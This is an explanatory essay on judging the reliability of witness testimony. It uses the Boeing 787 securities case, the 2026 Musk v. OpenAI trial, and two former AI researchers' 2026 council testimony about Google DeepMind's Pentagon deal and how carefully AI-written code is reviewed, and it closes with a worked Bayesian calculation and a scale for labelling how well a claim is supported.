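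A good description of a source can also be false. In 2009 the wings of Boeing's new 787-8 Dreamliner failed two stress tests, while executives continued to say that the plane would fly in June. Boeing then postponed the flight, and its shares fell by more than 10% in two days. Judge Posner (2013) recounted in *City of Livonia Employees’ Retirement System v. The Boeing Company* that the investors' first complaint cited internal emails without identifying anyone who had seen them, and the trial judge dismissed it. Their second complaint described its source as a senior Boeing engineer who had worked on the tests and had direct access to the files, and the judge let the case continue.

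The engineer, Bishnujee Singh, had worked for a contractor, never for Boeing. He testified in a deposition that he had worked on a later model and had no access to the messages, and he denied almost everything that the investors' investigator had reported. Nobody had shown him the complaint, and the lawyers hadn't spoken to him until six months after they filed it. The investigator had noticed that the managers he named didn't match what she could learn about Boeing's reporting lines.

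The trial judge dismissed the case without deciding whether Singh had lied to the investigator, lied in his deposition, or told the truth both times and been misreported by the investigator. Posner's court upheld the dismissal and asked the trial court to consider penalties for the investors' lawyers. The trial court penalised their firm in 2014, according to Morgan Lewis. On paper, Singh had the right title, access and basis of knowledge, but a phone call from the lawyers could have exposed the problem. Journalists avoid this failure when they read quotations back to the source.

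None of these courts determined whether the unnamed witnesses were right. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a complaint normally assumes that the specific facts in it are true and asks whether they would be enough. A witness can fail this test and still be right, and the Boeing complaint at first passed it with an account that later proved unreliable. The test also covers intent to deceive investors, which readers often don't need to settle. William Saunders' Senate testimony about OpenAI's security flaws would do well at showing how he knew about them, because he gave his job, his years there and the access he personally had. It would probably fail on intent, because a security flaw doesn't show that anyone lied to investors.

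### Musk v. OpenAI

Former OpenAI staff and directors testified at a full trial in 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024. He accused Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers and a nine-person jury. The jury heard from several people who had left the company or its board:

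- Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified in a recorded video. She was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as Bensinger and Babu (2026) reported. She also said that he had at times deceived her and others.
- Tasha McCauley, a former director, described concerns that Altman had not been open enough with the board for it to do its job, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.
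- Helen Toner, another former director, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist, also gave evidence. Musk's lawyers cited their testimony and Murati's while cross-examining Altman, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).
- Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety, was one of three witnesses that day who suggested OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. She had also joined other former employees in a 2025 friend-of-the-court brief, which was legal argument and not tested evidence.
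- Shivon Zilis, a former director who has children with Musk, testified too. Quartz (2026) listed her among the current and former insiders at the trial.

Murati, Sutskever and the former directors agreed about much of Altman's conduct, but their accounts were not fully independent. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the independent directors before they fired him. Most of its screenshots had come from Murati, and he acknowledged that he had known some of the claims only second-hand. Directors who relied on the memo were therefore relying partly on Murati, though McCauley and Toner could still say first-hand what Altman had told the board. The deposition made the memo's value much clearer, because someone who had only read the memo might have mistaken its contents for Sutskever's own observations.

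The American Bazaar (2026) reported that OpenAI also used testimony from some of these critics, playing recorded depositions from McCauley and Murati to show that leaders had thought massive outside investment was necessary. This evidence is fairly credible, since neither was trying to make Altman look good. It would also be awkward for OpenAI to rely on their testimony about investment but dismiss their testimony about honesty as hostile, though a witness can be right about one and wrong about the other.

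Brockman's personal journal was another important source. In a 2017 entry that became public before the trial, he wrote that it would have been a lie to say they were committed to the nonprofit if they adopted a for-profit form three months later. This private note is strong evidence of his thinking at the time. OpenAI replied that Musk had quoted the journal selectively. A trial can partly remedy selective quotation because Rule 106 lets the other side ask the court to admit whatever else the jury should see in fairness.

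Campbell's sworn testimony adds support to Kokotajlo's second-hand claim that the Bing tests in India lacked approval, which Microsoft's admission had left open. She testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 there before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to NeuronFeed, which summarises AI news. How much support this adds depends on how she knew, since she may have heard the same office story as Kokotajlo.

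Lawyers also asked about money. Joshua Achiam, who testified for OpenAI, confirmed under cross-examination that his stake in the company was worth more than $10 million, The American Bazaar reported. The stake gives him a reason to favour OpenAI, while Murati and Sutskever, who now run competing AI companies, may benefit from criticism of it. Musk also owns a competitor. Witnesses criticised Musk as well as Altman, telling jurors that Musk had a hot temper and lacked the technical competence to oversee AI development, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026).

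The jury found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict didn't depend on any of this. The jurors took less than two hours and didn't get past the first question on their form, which asked whether he had sued in time, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). He had three years to bring his claims. The jury unanimously found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury's role was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it (Fortune, 2026). Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS.

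The verdict doesn't show that the jury disbelieved Campbell, Murati or the former directors, or that it believed Altman. Jurors who believed all of the former employees' evidence could have returned the same verdict, because what Musk knew in 2021 doesn't depend on whether Altman misled his board in 2023. The verdict is therefore almost no evidence about whether those witnesses were right. The transcripts are far more useful. Anyone who wants to know whether the safety board reviewed GPT-4 before its release in India can check what Campbell said about how she knew, and whether OpenAI's lawyers challenged it.

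## Two claims assessed from start to finish

On 5 October 2026, Alex Turner told the New York City Council how he had tried to change Google's contract with the Pentagon. At the same hearing, Jacob Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at the labs and that people no longer check it carefully. Both claims are partly about things the speaker did or saw, and what they describe should have left records.

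For each claim, a reader first splits it into parts and asks how and when the speaker could have learned each one. The reader then considers what restrictions and motives could have shaped the wording, and next checks the company's response and any documents. The reader chooses a probability or a label only after completing these steps.

### Turner's proposal to Google DeepMind

Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind when the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Companies that agreed could no longer forbid a use, such as autonomous weapons, if it was legal. Turner testified that he sent Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures. According to Gioino, Turner said Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter, who had not finished evaluating them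 when Google signed.

Turner (2026), in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, gave a more detailed sequence:

- In March he drafted the proposal on vacation days and got comments from experts in military and surveillance law.
- On 1 April he messaged Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They read his message but didn't reply.
- He reminded them a few days later, and one of them referred him to more junior colleagues. Those colleagues seemed excited about the proposal but said he wouldn't hear back for months.
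- He went back to the two senior staff, pointed out that the Pentagon had set a deadline of 8 July, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. Again they read the message and didn't answer.
- On 27 April news outlets reported the deal. Turner learned of it at 11:45 p.m. from a group chat.

The table separates what Turner did and received from what he had to infer or learn from others.

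| Part of the account | How Turner knows | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| He wrote the proposal and sent it to Hassabis | He did it | The message and its attachment |
| Hassabis asked for an evaluation | He received the reply | The reply |
| The two executives never sent him an assessment | He would have received it | Their messages to him |
| They never finished evaluating the proposal | He infers this from not hearing back | Their notes and their messages to Hassabis |
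| The contract has no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance | Mostly from published reports | The contract |
| Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, never threatened to resign over the deal | He infers this from the contract's terms | Dean's own account |

"They never told me" and "they never finished" are different claims, because Dafoe and Larter might have given Hassabis their view without telling Turner. Lawyers might also have advised them not to discuss an ongoing negotiation with someone who was organising against it. Turner acknowledged in the essay, "I still don't know what happened", and allowed for a legitimate complication, but the testimony Gioino quoted was firmer.

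His other accounts differ slightly too. In the essay's introduction he wrote that Hassabis "routed" the proposal to policy staff, but according to Turner's summary of *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Hassabis told him to send it himself. If Hassabis forwarded it, the two executives had a direct request from their boss. If Turner did, they may have had only his word that Hassabis wanted an evaluation, which would make their silence easier to understand. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026), Turner also mentioned an initial review by relatively junior staff, so it would be wrong to say that nobody at DeepMind looked at the proposal. These differences are too small to suggest that he made anything up, but they are a reason to use the most careful version when repeating the story.

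Turner's view of Dean is weaker, and he called it a guess. He reasoned that if Dean had threatened to leave, the contract would contain at least some binding limits. But he agreed that the Pentagon would have refused the terms he proposed, so the contract could look the same if Dean had made the threat and Google had signed anyway. Turner also declined to describe his lunch with Dean in March, which might be his best evidence, so readers can't judge it.

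#### Date, restrictions and motives

Turner wrote his account while his knowledge was fresh. He left on 9 June, and *Why I Left Google DeepMind* is dated 15 July on his website, eleven weeks after the deal. While still employed, he had posted on X, "I spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this", which Fortune (2026) quoted on 4 May. That matches the essay, which dates the start of his campaign against the deal to late February, two months before the deal. The post is still Turner's own word, so it isn't corroboration, but it makes it very unlikely that he invented the campaign after he quit.

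One statement in the essay went out of date within three weeks. In July Turner criticised Dean for remaining at Google despite signing a 2018 pledge against supporting autonomous weapons. Dean then left, and on 5 August Turner added a note saying so and cautioning that no public information tied the departure to the Pentagon deal.

Confidentiality seems to have kept little out of the account of the proposal. Turner published a generic version, *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI Contracts*, so readers can judge whether the proposal was serious work, but they can't use it to confirm what Hassabis received or when.

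Turner opposed the deal, and his campaign grew out of anger at killings by Department of Homeland Security officers in January. These strong motives could lead him to interpret silence as neglect, but they are much less likely to have made him invent an exchange with Hassabis, who could deny it. Turner had not named Dafoe or Larter in the essay, and naming them in testimony made a false claim riskier because both could contradict him. He also wrote that he was unemployed and had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team, so he doesn't seem to have been helping a new employer.

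He also included some facts that favoured Google, such as its decision to stop bidding for a Pentagon drone contract. The Next Web reported that Google officially cited a lack of resources in February, but records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review. So Google did sometimes turn down military work on ethical grounds, and its official explanation was at best incomplete.

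#### Google's response and the documents

The Next Web reported that Google had confirmed the deal, and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that the US Department of War had named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks. The deal's terms are less certain. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cited a source who said the deal allowed "all lawful use", and relayed a report by The Information that Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asked.

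Turner told the council that the deal came "with no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying". "No binding restrictions" would be more accurate, since he wrote in the essay that the contract says what the military "should not" do but doesn't require it to comply. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quoted another DeepMind scientist, Andreas Kirsch, who called that language "meaningless weasel words". Kirsch's reading supports Turner on the contract but isn't evidence about what happened to the proposal.

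Transformer also noted that Google's managers had not commented after the deal. EconoTimes reported that Google says it applies oversight to its public-sector work, but that is too general to confirm or contradict Turner. A short statement from Dafoe or Larter about what they did with the 25 pages would be far more useful. Readers can search BetaNYC's transcript of the hearing to see whether Google's witness answered Turner, though BetaNYC advises checking quotations against the video.

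### Coxon's claim about code

Gioino reported Coxon as saying that AI now writes most of the code at "these companies" and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". Stan reported the same remarks, but Coxon is the only witness in both reports.

Coxon made one claim about how much code AI writes and another about people's habits, and judged the result dangerous. The claim about quantity is the easiest to accept, because companies have said similar things. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. A year later, Dario Amodei said that AI was already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic. Executives like to advertise such figures, while Coxon finds them alarming, so Coxon and the executives are unlikely to be exaggerating for the same reason. The percentage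 depends on whether a company counts lines, whole changes or accepted suggestions, but "most" is a safe description of AI's share at both labs where Coxon worked.

How carefully people check the code is harder to establish. In his research, Coxon saw directly how he and his teammates handled AI-written code, but he saw much less of how other teams handled it, such as those responsible for security. He never worked at Google or Meta, which also sent witnesses that day, so "these companies" should be read as OpenAI and Anthropic.

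When Coxon testified, his knowledge of Anthropic was less than a month old, and his knowledge of OpenAI was about five months old if he left around May. Code review probably changes quickly. At the fast rate of change used earlier for test procedures (0.7 a year), there is a 94% chance that the practice he saw at Anthropic was unchanged when he testified, and a 75% chance for OpenAI. Age is probably less of a problem than the 75% suggests, because people tend to check a tool's work less as it makes fewer mistakes. If OpenAI's habits changed after he left, they probably moved further in the direction he described.

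The bigger problem is the phrase "that carefully", which gives no baseline. Suppose engineers spend as many hours reviewing code as before, but AI has quadrupled the amount of code. The time per line falls by 75% even though nobody is putting in less effort. Or engineers may have replaced some of their reading with automated tests and AI reviewers, which might catch more bugs than tired people did. Coxon's description of people would be accurate in both cases, but the two cases have different implications for safety.

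A non-disclosure agreement would probably stop Coxon from publishing review records or describing a particular bug that reviewers missed. It would be less likely to stop him from giving a rough answer about his own habits, so a council member could have asked, "How much of the AI-written code you approved in August did you actually read?" Coxon wants AI development to slow down, and this claim helps his case, though his OpenAI shares gave him a small incentive not to make it. His campaign could easily have led him to overstate how far standards had slipped, but he is less likely to have invented the change.

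The remark by OpenAI's Dan Selsam that he barely looks at raw code, which Kokotajlo quoted to the Senate, provides some independent support. Selsam was describing his own work, spoke before Coxon testified, and had no obvious reason to help Coxon. But he is one person, and a researcher running experiments may check code less than an engineer who maintains a product.

A company statement that "engineers review all our code" wouldn't contradict Coxon, because someone can approve a change after a glance. These records would help much more:

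- the share of AI-written changes that went in without a person's approval
- the time reviewers spent on each hundred lines in 2025 and in 2026
- the results of a test in which a lab plants known bugs in AI-written code and counts how many its reviewers find

The third would measure care most directly. The METR staff who began working inside Anthropic in October may be able to see the first two for that company.

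### Combining the evidence

This example applies the arithmetic to the claim that people at the two labs no longer check AI-written code carefully. The numbers and the company's denial are hypothetical.

Suppose a reader starts at 30%, which is odds of 0.43. The reader thinks Coxon is six times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false, so his testimony raises the odds to 2.57, or 72%. A company then issues a general denial. The reader thinks it would do so 90% of the time if the claim were false and 70% of the time if it were true, which lowers the probability to 67%. Finally, Selsam's remark is twice as likely if the claim is true:

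$$0.43 \times 6 \times \frac{0.70}{0.90} \times 2 \approx 4.0$$

Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 80%. The order of the steps doesn't affect the result. The table shows how changing one or two assumptions affects it.

| Assumption | After the testimony | After the denial | After the second witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 72% | 67% | 80% |
| The second witness only repeats the first | 72% | 67% | 67% |
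| The testimony has a ratio of 2 instead of 6 | 46% | 40% | 57% |
| Ratio of 2, and the second witness only repeats the first | 46% | 40% | 40% |
| The reader starts at 10% instead of 30% | 40% | 34% | 51% |
| The company publishes records that contradict the claim | 72% | 18% | 30% |

The general denial has little effect, lowering the final figure in the top row from 84% to 80%. The last row uses a ratio of about 0.08, the same as in the earlier example of a company publishing dated test results. Those records would exactly offset the two witnesses' testimony and bring the figure back to 30%.

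The ratio for Coxon's testimony matters much more than the denial. A ratio of 6 may be too high, because someone who wanted to warn the public might say "not that carefully" about even a modest decline in checking. A figure between 57% and 80% therefore seems reasonable. A reader who wants to narrow that range should try to find out what Coxon meant by the phrase before collecting more opinions.

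### Choosing the words

A label should describe the kind of support a claim has, not how likely it is. Turner almost certainly sent Hassabis the proposal, but the public evidence for this comes from Turner. The scale below also covers one company statement. According to Turner, Hassabis said that "nothing's changed about our principles" after Google removed its bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles in February 2025.

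| Wording | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Established | Records, or an admission by the party with most reason to deny it | Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks |
| Well supported | Sources with different interests agree | AI writes most of the code at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Partly corroborated | Someone else independently confirms part of it | People at those two labs check AI-written code less carefully than they used to |
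| Credible but uncorroborated | A specific first-hand account with no independent support | Turner sent Hassabis 25 pages and never received an assessment |
| Inference | The speaker is drawing a conclusion about something they did not observe | Dafoe and Larter never finished their evaluation, and Dean never threatened to resign |
| Opinion | It depends on values, or on a risk that nobody can yet measure | The Pentagon deal was unethical, and poorly checked code is the biggest danger |
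| Contradicted | Public records conflict with it | Google's AI principles had not changed, if Hassabis meant that literally |

A claim can move between rows. If Hassabis confirmed the 1 April exchange, that would establish that Turner sent the proposal. But the claim that two executives never finished reading it would remain an inference until one of them, or someone who worked with them, described what they did.

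For now, a news story could fairly state that "Turner says he sent Google DeepMind's chief executive 25 pages of proposed safeguards and never received an assessment". Stating that "Google DeepMind ignored a plan to limit military AI" would present his inference as fact. A story about Coxon's claim could accurately state that "a former researcher says staff at OpenAI and Anthropic check AI-written code less carefully than before, and one current OpenAI researcher has said he barely reads code". Stating that "AI labs have stopped checking their code" would be inaccurate, because neither researcher said that.
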